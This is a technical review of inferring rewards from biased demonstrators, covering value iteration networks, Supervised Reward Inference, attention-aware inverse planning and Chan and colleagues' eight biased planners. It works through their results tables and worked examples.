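If the weights in *P*^V equal the discounted transition probabilities, each sweep is an ordinary step of value iteration. Suppose a move succeeds 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time, and γ = 0.95. The filter for the action "right" then has 0.76 on the right-hand neighbour, 0.095 on the squares above and below, and zero elsewhere. An agent that thought its moves succeeded 95% of the time would have about 0.90 on the right-hand neighbour. Training can therefore turn an optimal planner into an overconfident one by changing a few weights.

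The network is good at forward planning. Tamar and colleagues trained one on optimal behaviour, and it reached the goal 99.3% of the time on new 16-by-16 boards with obstacles. An ordinary convolutional network, which has no built-in planning steps, reached it 87.6% of the time.

The value iteration network is still only an approximate planner, partly because it uses the same filters everywhere. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that its transition probabilities cannot vary with position, so a filter cannot represent a wall blocking a move in one particular square. In Tamar and colleagues' experiments, a large negative reward for obstacles compensated for this. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah recalled that the network was learning poorly, so he tried to work out by hand which weights would produce optimal planning. He found that the original design had no such weights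 for these boards. Adding one convolutional layer to the part that processes rewards made optimal planning possible and also improved the trained network.

The number of sweeps also limits how far ahead the network can plan. Values spread outwards by about one square per sweep. Shah and colleagues used ten sweeps, but crossing a 14-by-14 board from corner to corner takes 26 moves even without walls. Tamar and colleagues used more sweeps for larger boards, including 20 for 16-by-16 boards in one experiment. Shah told Filan that his own horizon was probably too short for exact value iteration, so the network is somewhat myopic even when it imitates an optimal agent.

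### Inferring rewards by gradient descent

Training reduces the cross-entropy between the network's policy and the demonstrator's. For each square, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to an action, averaged over the demonstrator's action probabilities. Gradient descent on this error trains the planner by adjusting the network's weights while the rewards are fixed. It also infers the demonstrator's rewards, by adjusting the reward of each square while the weights are fixed.

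The five-square board from earlier shows how the second step works. Suppose the observer knows that the left-hand prize is worth 1, assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner with β = 1, and starts by guessing that the right-hand prize is worth 2. In square 2, stepping right is then worth 1.62 and stepping left is worth 1, so the planner steps right 65% of the time, while the demonstrator does so 81% of the time. Any increase in the right-hand prize raises the value of stepping right by 0.81 times as much, so the slope of the error is 0.81 × (0.65 − 0.81), or about −0.13. Because the slope is negative, the algorithm raises its guess until the two percentages match at a prize of 3.

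If the demonstrator always steps right, the predicted share of right steps never reaches the observed 100%, because the Boltzmann formula gives every action some probability. The observer's reward estimate keeps rising until training stops, so its final size means little, but the observer still learns that the right-hand prize is better.

A planner can choose the right actions and still be useless for this kind of inference. Shah's hand-made weights gave the optimal policy, but he described cases where the best action had a *Q* of about 3.3 and the next best about 3.25. Under the Boltzmann formula, an agent choosing between those two actions would pick the better one only 51% of the time, which poorly describes an agent that always takes the best action.

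### Two ways to learn the planner

Algorithm 1 trains the network on 7,000 boards for which it has both the demonstrator's policy and the true reward, then freezes the weights and infers the rewards on the other 1,000 boards.

Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and relies on the demonstrator being close to optimal. It works in three stages:

1. It simulates optimal agents on 7,000 extra boards and trains the network to imitate them.
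2. It uses that network to make a first guess at the rewards behind all 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies.
3. It adjusts the weights and the rewards together so that they fit those policies better.

Starting the planner at optimality supplies an assumption that, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, behaviour alone cannot supply. It imposes this assumption only loosely, because how far the planner drifts from optimality depends on the step size and the length of training. Filan suggested penalising movement away from the optimal weights. Shah agreed that this might be better and said that initialisation was just the first approach he had tried.

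Shah and colleagues made the assumed planners by training the same network on either simulated optimal or simulated Boltzmann-rational agents and then freezing it. They also tested an exact planner, which replaces the network with value iteration itself. Because the maximum in value iteration is awkward for gradient descent, they used a smooth substitute, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

The appendix to the paper gives the percent reward for each demonstrator and method:

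| Demonstrator | Network, assumed optimal | Network, assumed Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
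| Noisy optimal (Boltzmann) | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| **Average** | **67.0** | **79.7** | **89.5** | **86.4** | **71.9** |

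On average, both learning algorithms beat both assumed planners that use the same network. This supports the hypothesis Shah and colleagues tested, but the results differ greatly between noiseless and noisy demonstrators.

### From one type of agent to another

The two assumed-planner columns in effect test transfer. A network learns to imitate one type of agent, and the observer then uses it to interpret another. Algorithm 1 is the comparison, because its network learns from the same type of agent that it is later used to interpret.

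Two pairs of cells in the table show that this comparison is fair. When the demonstrator is optimal, Algorithm 1 scores 86.9 and the network that assumes optimality scores 87.3, both having learned from optimal agents. When the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, Algorithm 1 scores 91.4 and the network that assumes Boltzmann rationality scores 90.7. Both differences are within these cells' margins of error of 1 to 2 points.

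A network that learned from optimal behaviour transfers almost perfectly to the noiseless agents. It and Algorithm 1 both average 86.6 across the six of them. The network loses 4 or 5 points on the two hyperbolic agents, but on the overconfident agent it scores 5 points higher than the network that learned from overconfident agents. A 5-point gap is therefore too small to attribute confidently to the planner mismatch.

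The exact planner shows the same pattern more clearly because the network's errors don't obscure the result. It assumes nearly optimal behaviour and recovers between 96% and 99% of the reward from every noiseless agent except the myopic one. It scores slightly higher on the underconfident agent than on the optimal one.

In the treat example, a single walk by a hyperbolic agent could mislead the observer completely. The losses are small here partly because the observer sees what the agent would do from every square. The scoring is also lenient. Shah told Filan that it mostly tests whether the inference finds the square with the highest reward, with some credit for smaller rewards along the way. An observer who misjudges how bad a pit is, as in the example above, scores only slightly worse on a board where the best route seldom passes one.

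Myopia hurts performance more, with a score of 87.5 for the exact planner. This is probably because a myopic policy shows which squares attract the agent from nearby, but not which of two distant squares it would prefer. The best square can then look no better than the alternatives.

Noise is far more harmful. The network that learned from optimal agents recovers only 8.5% of the reward from a Boltzmann-rational agent, and 7.0% when the agent is also overconfident. The reverse mismatch does much less harm. The network that learned from Boltzmann-rational agents averages 74.6% on the noiseless agents, 12 points below Algorithm 1, and scores at least 70.7% on every demonstrator. Of the two planners, Boltzmann rationality is therefore much safer to assume when the demonstrator is unknown. By the time of the interview, Shah mostly agreed with a general argument for assuming it, which is that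 a model of behaviour should give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one.

The results for the six noisy agents vary widely, however. Assuming optimality works badly for the noisy optimal agent and well for the noisy underconfident one, although both use the same formula with the same β. This is likely because each planner computes its own *Q* values, so the formula makes some agents much noisier than others. An agent chooses the better of two actions 62% of the time if their *Q* values differ by 0.5, and 99% of the time if they differ by 5.

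The appendix offers a way to check this, because it also reports how well each method predicts the demonstrator's actions. For the method with the best predictions, the table below shows how much accuracy falls when the agent becomes noisy:

| Planner | Actions predicted, noiseless | Actions predicted, noisy | Percent reward from noisy agent, assuming optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 72.4% | 67.1% | 8.5 |
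| Overconfident | 72.8% | 68.0% | 7.0 |
| Sophisticated | 71.2% | 68.5% | 51.5 |
| Naive | 71.1% | 68.5% | 52.8 |
| Myopic | 62.8% | 62.4% | 77.7 |
| Underconfident | 72.0% | 72.2% | 86.7 |

Inference does worse on agents that lose more predictability. This pattern suggests that the column mainly measures how random each agent is, though six agents are too few to prove it.

Even so, a score of 8.5 is surprisingly low. Smaller rewards offset a larger β in the Boltzmann formula, so an observer who assumes too little noise should be able to compensate by scaling down all the inferred rewards by the same factor, which would lead to the same plan. Gradient descent evidently did not find such a solution with either the network or the exact planner, and Shah and colleagues do not explain why. The search method or the exact form of the planners may have contributed to the failure, along with the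 wrong assumption about noise.

The clearest harm from a systematic bias appears among the noisy agents. The network that learned from Boltzmann-rational agents scores 77.3 on the noisy naive agent and 74.5 on the noisy sophisticated one, while Algorithm 1 scores 98.5 and 98.8. Differences in noise level cannot fully explain these gaps of more than 20 points, because the same network scores 91.3 on the underconfident agent, whose noise level is further from the Boltzmann-rational agent's than theirs are.

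### What the learning algorithms learned

Algorithm 2 without joint training is identical to assuming an optimal planner, so the difference between those two columns shows the effect of joint training. Joint training raises the average only from 86.6 to 87.0 on the noiseless agents, but from 47.4 to 85.8 on the noisy agents. The network therefore learned from joint training that the demonstrators make random errors, but there is little sign that it learned about their systematic errors. On the noisy hyperbolic agents, where knowledge of the bias matters most, Algorithm 2 does about as well as assuming Boltzmann rationality.

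Algorithm 1 learned about hyperbolic discounting. It beats Algorithm 2 by 22 or 23 points on the two noisy hyperbolic agents, which accounts for its higher average. On the other ten agents, Algorithm 2 is ahead by 0.7 points on average, although it has no known rewards. Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help considerably more. He and his coauthors suggest that Algorithm 2 benefits from starting with a near-optimal planner, which is a good approximation for most of these agents, while Algorithm 1 has to learn everything from the demonstrations.

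Algorithm 1 has some of its lowest scores on the overconfident agents, at 82.1 and 79.2, and its highest on the noisy hyperbolic ones, even though the network's structure should make overconfidence the easiest bias to learn. Overconfidence requires only different filter weights, whereas hyperbolic discounting requires separate *Q* values for each delay. The noisy hyperbolic agents may be more informative, since Boltzmann noise reveals how much better one option is than another.

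### Accurate predictions from a meaningless reward

Shah and colleagues also ran Algorithm 2 without its first two stages, so that the planner and the rewards both started from random values. Percent reward fell to 2.6, and a version that alternated between training the planner and training the rewards averaged −3.9. With the optimal starting point, the same two versions scored 86.4 and 85.0.

The figure of 2.6 may be unreliable, because the appendix gives the same score and margin of error, 2.6 ± 3.7, for all twelve demonstrators. Separate training runs are unlikely to match like this. Either one result was entered for every demonstrator by mistake, or the inferred rewards did not depend on the demonstrator. The alternating version's scores vary between demonstrators, from −0.8 to −8.7, and lead to the same conclusion. A random reward would also earn about zero on these boards, as Shah pointed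 out to Filan, because the positive and negative rewards are roughly symmetric.

To test prediction, Shah and colleagues kept the rewards in place but moved the walls, then compared the predicted actions with the demonstrator's. Joint training from random values predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% when it started from an optimal planner, and it was the most accurate method for all twelve demonstrators. The learned planner and reward together described the behaviour well, but the reward was useless for optimisation. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof allows for this outcome, and here ordinary training produced it without a deliberately designed perverse planner. A researcher who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that recovered almost none of the reward.

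The exact planner shows the opposite pattern. It recovers 98.1% of the optimal agent's reward but predicts only 25.7% of its actions, compared with 20% for random guessing among five actions. Shah and colleagues note that a square often has several optimal actions, which limits the accuracy of every method, but that cannot explain why the exact planner predicts actions so much less accurately than the network. It may have inferred a reward that reproduces the policy only with the original walls. The observer can put any reward on any square, so many rewards fit the same policy on one board, and they may lead to different behaviour when the walls move.

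### Does approximate planning cancel the gain?

Shah and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the loss from using a neural network as the planner "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases. Their evidence comes from the optimal demonstrator, for which the exact planner recovers 98.1% of the reward, and they report 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2. But 86.2% matches the appendix's score for the alternating version. The joint version, which they call Algorithm 2, scores 88.5%, so its loss is just under 10 points instead of 12.

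An optimal demonstrator has no bias to learn and is the most favourable case for an exact planner that assumes optimality. The conclusion also extends to the other noiseless agents. Across all six agents, the exact planner averages 95.8, while Algorithms 1 and 2 average 86.6 and 87.0. Replacing the exact planner with the network lowers the average by about 9 points, and learning the planner gains at most half a point over assuming optimality with the same network.

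On the noisy agents, the exact planner averages 48.1, compared with 92.5 for Algorithm 1 and 85.8 for Algorithm 2. Its overall average of 71.9 is below those of both learning algorithms. It is also below the 79.7 of the approximate network that assumes Boltzmann rationality, so for these demonstrators, allowing for noise matters much more than planning exactly.

A fairer test would use an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, which Shah and colleagues did not include. Shah told Filan that such a planner would do better than the network trained to imitate one. For noiseless agents, exact planning adds 9 points under the assumption of optimality. If it added as much here, the average would rise from 79.7 to about 89, close to Algorithm 1's 89.5. This rough estimate suggests that the loss from approximating the planner would be about as large as the gain from learning one.

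An observer who sees the whole policy can tell whether the agent acts randomly, so the observer could combine two methods from the table, using the exact planner for noiseless agents and the network that assumes Boltzmann rationality for noisy ones. This rule would average 90.3, slightly more than Algorithm 1, without using known rewards or learning about systematic biases. It would still do poorly on the noisy hyperbolic agents, where Algorithm 1 recovers over 20 points more.

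## Training directly on behaviour with known rewards

Algorithm 1 used boards with known rewards to learn a planner, then searched for the rewards that would make this planner reproduce new behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues use the same kind of data without learning a planner. Their method, Supervised Reward Inference (SRI), trains a neural network on examples of behaviour with known rewards, so that it can predict the reward from the behaviour. They first posted the method in February 2025 and published a revised version in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026. They treat behaviour as an indication of a goal, even when it is not an attempt to reach that goal. For example, someone who points at a shelf shows where a box should go without moving the box.

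### The network and its loss

For each training task, the data contain a set of trajectories (records of the states the demonstrator passed through) and a set of states labelled with their rewards. The labelled states don't have to be ones that the demonstrator visited. One part of the network, *f*, compresses the trajectories into a list of numbers that describes the task. Another part, *g*, takes that list and a state, and predicts the reward there. Training minimises the average squared error:

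$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(g(S, f(T_1,\dots,T_N)) - R(S)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the trajectories, *S* is a labelled state and *R* is the true reward.

Inside *f*, one transformer (the type of network behind language models) turns each trajectory into 100 numbers. A second transformer, which ignores the order of its inputs, combines the results into 256 numbers for the whole task. The network does this once per task, no matter how many states it scores afterwards.

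Suppose that on the five-square board the larger prize is equally often on the left and on the right, and the observer sees a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 step right from square 2. The right-hand prize is then worth 3 with probability 69% and 1 with probability 31%. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average, which is 2.38 for the right-hand prize and 1.62 for the left-hand one. The network can learn these predictions without being given the Boltzmann formula, because 69% of the training tasks that contain such a step have the larger prize on the right.

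### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that SRI is asymptotically Bayes-optimal. As the number of training tasks grows, a machine that plans for the inferred reward comes as close as the observed behaviour allows to the highest expected true reward. The proof has three steps:

1. Planning for the average reward is the best response to uncertainty about the reward. On the small board, going right from square 2 is worth 0.81 × 2.38 = 1.93 under the average reward, which equals a 69% chance of 2.43 plus a 31% chance of 0.81.
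2. With enough data, the network's predictions approach this average in every state and for every behaviour that the demonstrators can produce.
3. If every prediction is within δ of the average, the resulting policy loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ).

The theorem requires bounded returns and technical conditions that keep the network's output from jumping between similar inputs. The network must also be flexible enough to represent the correct average, and the labelled states must cover every state the machine could reach. Training must find the lowest possible error, which gradient descent does not guarantee, and new behaviour must come from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

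Even when all of this holds, the inferred reward can be wrong. The demonstrator that looks only two moves ahead steps left from square 2 whichever end has the larger prize, so SRI would predict 2 for both ends. A machine planning for that reward would also go left and miss the larger prize half the time, and no method could do better on that evidence.

The labels also resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. If the demonstrators minimise their reward, the training pairs show this, and the network learns to interpret their behaviour accordingly.

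### The gridworld benchmark again

In the revised version, Schwarzer and colleagues reran the 2019 benchmark, using as much of the original code as possible. Of the 7,000 boards with known rewards, they used 5,000 to train the network and 2,000 for validation, to choose its best version. They tested that version on the other 1,000 boards and repeated the whole experiment 30 times.

Because the demonstrators on these boards supply whole policies, Schwarzer and colleagues replaced the trajectory encoder with a U-Net, an image-processing network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. The network takes the demonstrator's action probabilities in each square, along with the walls and coordinates, and outputs a reward for every square.

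SRI scored near the ceiling for every demonstrator. The rerun compared it with Algorithm 1 and with the networks that assume an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational planner. Algorithm 1's original scores were furthest below the ceiling on the noisy overconfident and myopic agents, and almost reached it on the noisy hyperbolic ones. The comparison did not include the exact planner, which had already scored near the ceiling on five of the six noiseless agents without any known rewards, so SRI's advantage over the best earlier method is small for those five.

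Schwarzer and colleagues were surprised that a network with no built-in knowledge of planning did so well. They related this to a wider pattern in machine learning, where methods with fewer built-in assumptions often perform better once they have enough data. Value iteration is a strong assumption to build in, and the 2019 network could carry it out only approximately.

The training objective probably matters too. Algorithm 1 trains its planner to predict actions, which does not guarantee useful *Q* values, whereas SRI's training penalises errors in the reward.

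SRI also learns which rewards are typical. Every board has seven rewarded squares, so the U-Net can learn to predict zero almost everywhere, while Algorithm 1 can put a reward on any square. Some of SRI's advantage may come from this knowledge of the boards rather than from a better model of the demonstrators. Restricting Algorithm 1 to seven rewarded squares would show how much of the advantage comes from this knowledge.

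### Robot arms that gesture, miss and circle

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested SRI on a simulated robot arm from Meta-World, a standard set of robotics tasks. In the reach task the hand must move to a goal position, and in the pick-place task it must carry an object there. The score is 1 minus the remaining distance to the goal, measured as a fraction of the starting distance and averaged over the episode. Doing nothing scores 0, and moving away from the goal scores below 0. Even a perfect policy scores below 1, because reaching the goal takes time. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.957 on reach and 0.903 on pick-place.

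The demonstrators were programs that indicated the goal in different ways:

- A gesturing demonstrator starts from a random position and moves its hand towards the goal, without touching the object.
- A noisy demonstrator heads for the goal, but at each step has probability ε of heading for a random place instead.
- An offset demonstrator heads for a point α times as far from the centre of the table as the goal, in the same direction. With α = 1 it is accurate, and with α = −1 it goes to the mirror image of the goal.
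- A circling demonstrator draws a circle around the mirror image of the goal. The arm cannot always reach the far side of the circle, so averaging its positions does not give the centre.

The pick-place rewards that SRI inferred from 100 gestures per task led to a score of 0.822, with a standard error of 0.051. Three imitation methods, which try to reproduce the demonstrations, all scored about zero because copying a gesture does not move the object. The comparison shows that treating gestures as the desired behaviour fails on this task. Because the imitation methods had no labelled rewards, it does not show whether SRI uses labels better than another method would.

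On the reach task, a single demonstration from an offset demonstrator was enough to learn a nearly optimal policy, whatever the offset. Noise hurt performance more because random movements obscure the goal, which a consistent offset still determines exactly. Even so, with ε = 0.87, SRI performed well from one demonstration and better from more.

### How many labels it needs

Schwarzer and colleagues used the circling demonstrator to measure how performance depends on the amount of training data:

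| Training tasks | Labels per task | Reach score | Pick-place score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.018 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.792 | 0.269 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.812 | 0.502 |
| 320 | 100 | 0.780 | 0.221 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.866 | 0.768 |
| 320 | 10,000 | 0.893 | 0.708 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.860 | 0.614 |
| 1,280 | 1,000 | 0.916 | 0.715 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.930 | 0.784 |

SRI can learn a reasonable reach reward from as few as 8,000 labels, though the score at that size is only about half of what the true reward allows. The variety of tasks mattered more than the number of labels. On both reach and pick-place, SRI scored higher with 128,000 labels spread over 1,280 tasks than with 800,000 labels from 80 tasks. This makes learning from people harder, because each new task needs a person whose reward the experimenter already knows.

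The dip in the pick-place scores at 320 tasks is smaller than its margin of error. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute it to the network's limited size and say it disappears with larger networks.

### Rewards that a planner can exploit

SRI's worst failures came from small errors in the inferred reward. If the labelled states missed a region that the machine could reach, the network sometimes predicted high rewards there, and a policy trained on those predictions got stuck collecting the rewards. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch, which means that a learned reward has low error on its data but still leads to a policy that performs badly.

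The theorem avoids the problem by requiring a small error in every state. In the robot experiments, rewards ran from −3 to 3 and γ was 0.9, so an error of at most 0.1 in every state could lower the total discounted reward by at most 2, out of a possible range of 60. Training, however, minimises the average error. If the network predicts 3 instead of −3 in one state out of 10,000, the average squared error rises by only 0.0036, but a machine that finds this state and stays there gets the highest predicted reward and the lowest true reward.

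In the pick-place task, training ran into problems even on well-covered states. The reward included a large bonus for success and smaller rewards for approaching and grasping the object. When a network was too small to fit both, fitting the bonus reduced its squared error most, and the resulting policies often never picked the object up. Schwarzer and colleagues countered this by raising the share of pick-place states in the training data from 5% to 20% as training went on.

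Results from a variant of the method suggest that the demonstrations themselves were informative enough. The variant predicts the goal's position instead of a reward, and a ready-made controller then carries the object there. With circling demonstrators and only 80 training tasks, it scored 0.764 on pick-place, while SRI scored between 0.018 and 0.502. The variant had an advantage because its controller could already grasp, but the result still shows that the network could find the goal from so few tasks. Most of SRI's shortfall must therefore have come from learning a reward and optimising it.

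### Demonstrators outside the training data

SRI needs no model of the demonstrator's planner, but the planner, or the mixture of planners, has to stay the same between training and use. Schwarzer and colleagues state this condition, and when they write that SRI handles arbitrary behaviour, they mean any fixed class of behaviour for which labelled examples exist.

Their experiments all meet the condition. A network trained on circling demonstrators is tested on other circling demonstrators with new goals. They report no test on a type of demonstrator absent from the training data, so SRI's near-ceiling scores are not evidence about planner mismatch. The closest test is in the 2019 benchmark, where the network trained on optimal agents failed badly on Boltzmann-rational ones. That network learned a planner, though, so SRI might fail on different agents or by a different amount.

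If SRI learned perfectly from offset demonstrators with α = −1 and then observed an accurate one, it would place the goal at the mirror image of its true position. The behaviour would not reveal the mistake, because the goals lie in a region that is symmetric about the centre of the table, so mirrored and accurate demonstrators visit the same places. This is the same ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, and the labels resolve it only for the demonstrators that supplied them.

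A less extreme mismatch can be just as misleading. In the earlier example with two treats and a prize, the myopic agent goes to treat A although the prize is worth 2.4 times as much. Suppose SRI was trained on optimal agents whose treat and prize values were drawn uniformly from the same range. Optimal agents go to A only when the treat is worth at least as much as the prize, and in those cases the treat averages two-thirds of the maximum value and the prize one-third. SRI would therefore infer from the myopic agent's choice that the prize is worth half as much as the treat.

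The naive agent's walk to treat B causes a different problem. If the treats are identical, no optimal agent takes that route, so the training data contain nothing like it. The theorem then places no limit on the error, and the prediction depends on how the network extrapolates.

Training on a mixture of planners would widen the range of demonstrators that SRI can interpret. The theorem covers this case, and the best prediction becomes an average over the planners that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by each planner's probability. But someone has to choose the mixture, and it would have to include the new demonstrator's planner in a realistic proportion. This is easy with artificial demonstrators, whereas with people it requires labelled behaviour from the same population doing similar tasks.

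### Fixing the reward and inferring the bias

If a new demonstrator's bias may differ from that of earlier ones, an observer could first measure it on tasks where the reward is known. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated drivers who fail to notice things. Its observer knows the reward and infers the bias, the reverse of the usual problem.

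The simulated driver chooses a set of objects *C* to pay attention to and then plans optimally as if nothing else existed. It chooses the set at the start of each drive, with probability

$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\Bigl(V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Bigr)$$

where *V* is the true value of following the resulting plan, |*C*| is the number of objects in the set (the cost of attention), and *n*ᵢ is the number of those objects of type *i*. The weights λᵢ are the driver's biases. With λ = −10 for ice, the driver is more likely to notice an ice patch than to ignore it only if ignoring it would cost more than 11 units of reward. To infer the weights, the observer adds up the probability of the observed drive over all possible sets and finds the weights that make this total highest.

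In a small gridworld with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 and recorded 125 drives from each. The observer recovered the weights for ice and cones well but did much worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and ends the drive. If ignoring a car reduces the reward by at least that much, even a driver with a weight of −50 will almost certainly notice it, so drivers with very different weights behave identically.

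For a harder test, Banerjee and colleagues used a driving simulator with ten real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. The biases concerned the direction and movement of other vehicles, and the driver attended to one vehicle in each drive. They sampled 215 sets of weights and generated 80 trajectories for each, or 12 minutes of driving. The estimates followed the true weights closely, and in a separate test on 30 sets of weights, the error levelled off at about 12 minutes of data.

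In both tests, the observer's model of attention matched the one that generated the behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues tested a planner mismatch separately, on one gridworld layout. They recorded 100 drives by a driver that tended to overlook ice, and gave them to an IRL algorithm that assumed full attention. The algorithm was also given the true reward, but it could add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount factor.

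No combination of these adjustments reproduced the driving. The real driver crossed two ice patches between the cones about equally often, but the fitted policy crossed mainly the first, behaved more randomly and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Banerjee and colleagues chose this layout to show that such failures can happen, so it gives little evidence of how common they are. The bonuses were also restrictive because the algorithm could not reward the two patches separately.

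SRI could give wrong results for a driver with unfamiliar weights, whereas the attention model can be refitted from 12 minutes of that driver's behaviour. But a researcher has to specify the possible biases in advance, and a driver who errs for some other reason would again cause a mismatch. Banerjee and colleagues leave joint inference of the reward and biases, and tests on human drivers, to later work.

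## Eight biased planners made by altering one equation

To compare several planning biases on equal terms, Chan and colleagues took the Bellman update from value iteration and changed one part of it at a time. This gave eight biased planners, each with a parameter that sets the strength of the bias. The researchers then inferred rewards from the resulting behaviour, first assuming the correct planner and then a Boltzmann-rational one.

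### What each planner changes

For each action, the unaltered update computes the expected sum of the reward *r* and γ times the value *V* of the next state. It then sets the current state's value to the largest of these sums.

Two small examples illustrate the alterations. In the gamble, a move has an 80% chance of reaching a prize worth 4 and a 20% chance of falling into a hole worth −10, so the move is worth 1.2 on average. In the walk, the next step gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 3, so with γ = 0.99 the step is worth 3.97.

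| Planner | Part it changes | New form | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Maximum over actions | Average, weighted by the exponential of β times each value | Actions worth 1 and 3 average 2.76 at β = 1 |
| Illusion of control | Transition probabilities | Each raised to the power *n*, then rescaled | Gamble worth 3.2 at *n* = 2 |
| Optimism | Transition probabilities | Each multiplied by the exponential of ω(*r* + γ*V*), then rescaled | Gamble worth 3.2 at ω = 0.1 |
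| Prospect bias | Reward | log(1 + gain), or −*c* log(1 + loss) | Gamble worth −0.15 at *c* = 3 |
| Extremal | Sum of reward and future value | The larger of *r* and (1 − α)*r* + α*V* | Walk worth 3 at α = 1 |
| Myopic discount | Discount factor | A smaller γ | Walk worth 2.5 at γ = 0.5 |
| Myopic horizon | Number of sweeps | Stop after *h* sweeps | Walk worth 1 at *h* = 1 |
| Hyperbolic | Discounting | (*r* + *V*)/(1 + *kV*) | Walk worth 1 at *k* = 1 |

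Illusion of control exaggerates the probability of the likeliest outcome, while optimism exaggerates that of the best one. They give similar values here only because the gamble's likelier outcome is also the better one. A negative ω instead makes the agent a pessimist, and an *n* below 1 makes it underestimate its control. At *n* = 0.1, the agent thinks the gamble is close to a coin toss and values it at −2.5.

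Prospect bias is named after Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. The logarithm shrinks large gains and losses, and *c* sets how much losses matter relative to gains. The extremal planner models people who judge an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasted. It maximises the largest single reward along its path when α = 1, and chooses the largest immediate reward when α = 0.

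The hyperbolic planner differs from those of the same name in Evans and colleagues' work, which track the delay to each reward. Chan and colleagues borrowed a formula that does not represent delay explicitly and stores one value for each state. The planner therefore cannot mispredict its own later choices, and it has no separate naive and sophisticated versions.

Their form of the equation also removes the change of preference that makes hyperbolic discounting interesting. For a single reward *R* that arrives after *d* steps of waiting, repeated updates give

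$$V = \frac{R}{1 + kRd}, \qquad \frac{1}{V} = \frac{1}{R} + kd$$

Each step of waiting adds the same *k* to 1/*V*, whatever the size of the reward, so two rewards keep their ranking as they get closer. With *k* = 1, this agent values 100 dollars now at 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow at 0.99. When the same sums are 30 and 31 days away, it values them at 0.0333 and 0.0322 and still prefers the 100 dollars. An ordinary hyperbolic discounter would prefer the 110 dollars with those delays.

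The original formula does not have this problem. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014) explain in *Discounting of reward sequences* that it includes a scaling factor equal to the reward the agent expects, because otherwise the agent would discount large rewards too fast. With this factor, the discounting of a single reward follows the usual hyperbola. Even so, when Zarr and colleagues tested 25 people on sequences of hypothetical payments, a model that discounts each payment separately generally fitted the participants' choices better than this formula did. We can therefore infer little about agents that give in to temptation from the results for Chan and colleagues' hyperbolic planner.

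### Sixty-four candidate rewards

The main test used 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.99. Each action in each state could lead to two next states, with random probabilities. Three of the states gave a reward when the agent left them. Each reward could take four values, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate reward functions, all equally likely at the start.

For each of the 64 candidate rewards, Chan and colleagues ran the demonstrator ten times from each of the seven unrewarded states and recorded 3, 15 or 30 steps. This produced 89,600 records across the 20 environments for each combination of planner, setting and record length. The observer computed the exact posterior over the 64 candidates.

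The score is the average log loss. An observer who ignores the behaviour and always answers with the prior gives the true reward a probability of 1/64 and scores ln 64, or about 4.16. An observer who scores higher than this would have done better to ignore the behaviour. This can't happen on average when the observer assumes the correct planner, because the expected loss then equals the average uncertainty left after seeing the behaviour, which can't exceed the uncertainty in the prior.

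Short records limit what even a perfect observer can learn. Three choices between two actions can provide at most 3 × ln 2 = 2.08 nats of information about the reward, so the average loss after three steps is at least 2.08 under any planner. This limit does not apply here after thirty steps.

### Biased agents can be more informative

In these environments, biased agents sometimes revealed their reward more clearly than rational ones. When the observer assumed the correct planner and had enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that gave a lower loss than rational behaviour. The gap was widest with 30 steps. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

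At 30 steps, the most informative planner was the optimist with ω = 3.16, followed by illusion of control with *n* = 0.1 and Boltzmann with β = 10. With ω = 3.16, the optimist would be virtually certain of winning the prize in the gamble above. An *n* of 0.1 is the opposite of an illusion of control, since the agent believes that its actions hardly affect where it goes.

Chan and colleagues confirmed the differences with a statistical test, but the test compared the best setting of each bias with the rational planner, which has only one setting. There were also so many records that even a small difference would be statistically significant. The effect appeared again in a structured environment, which is better evidence that it is general.

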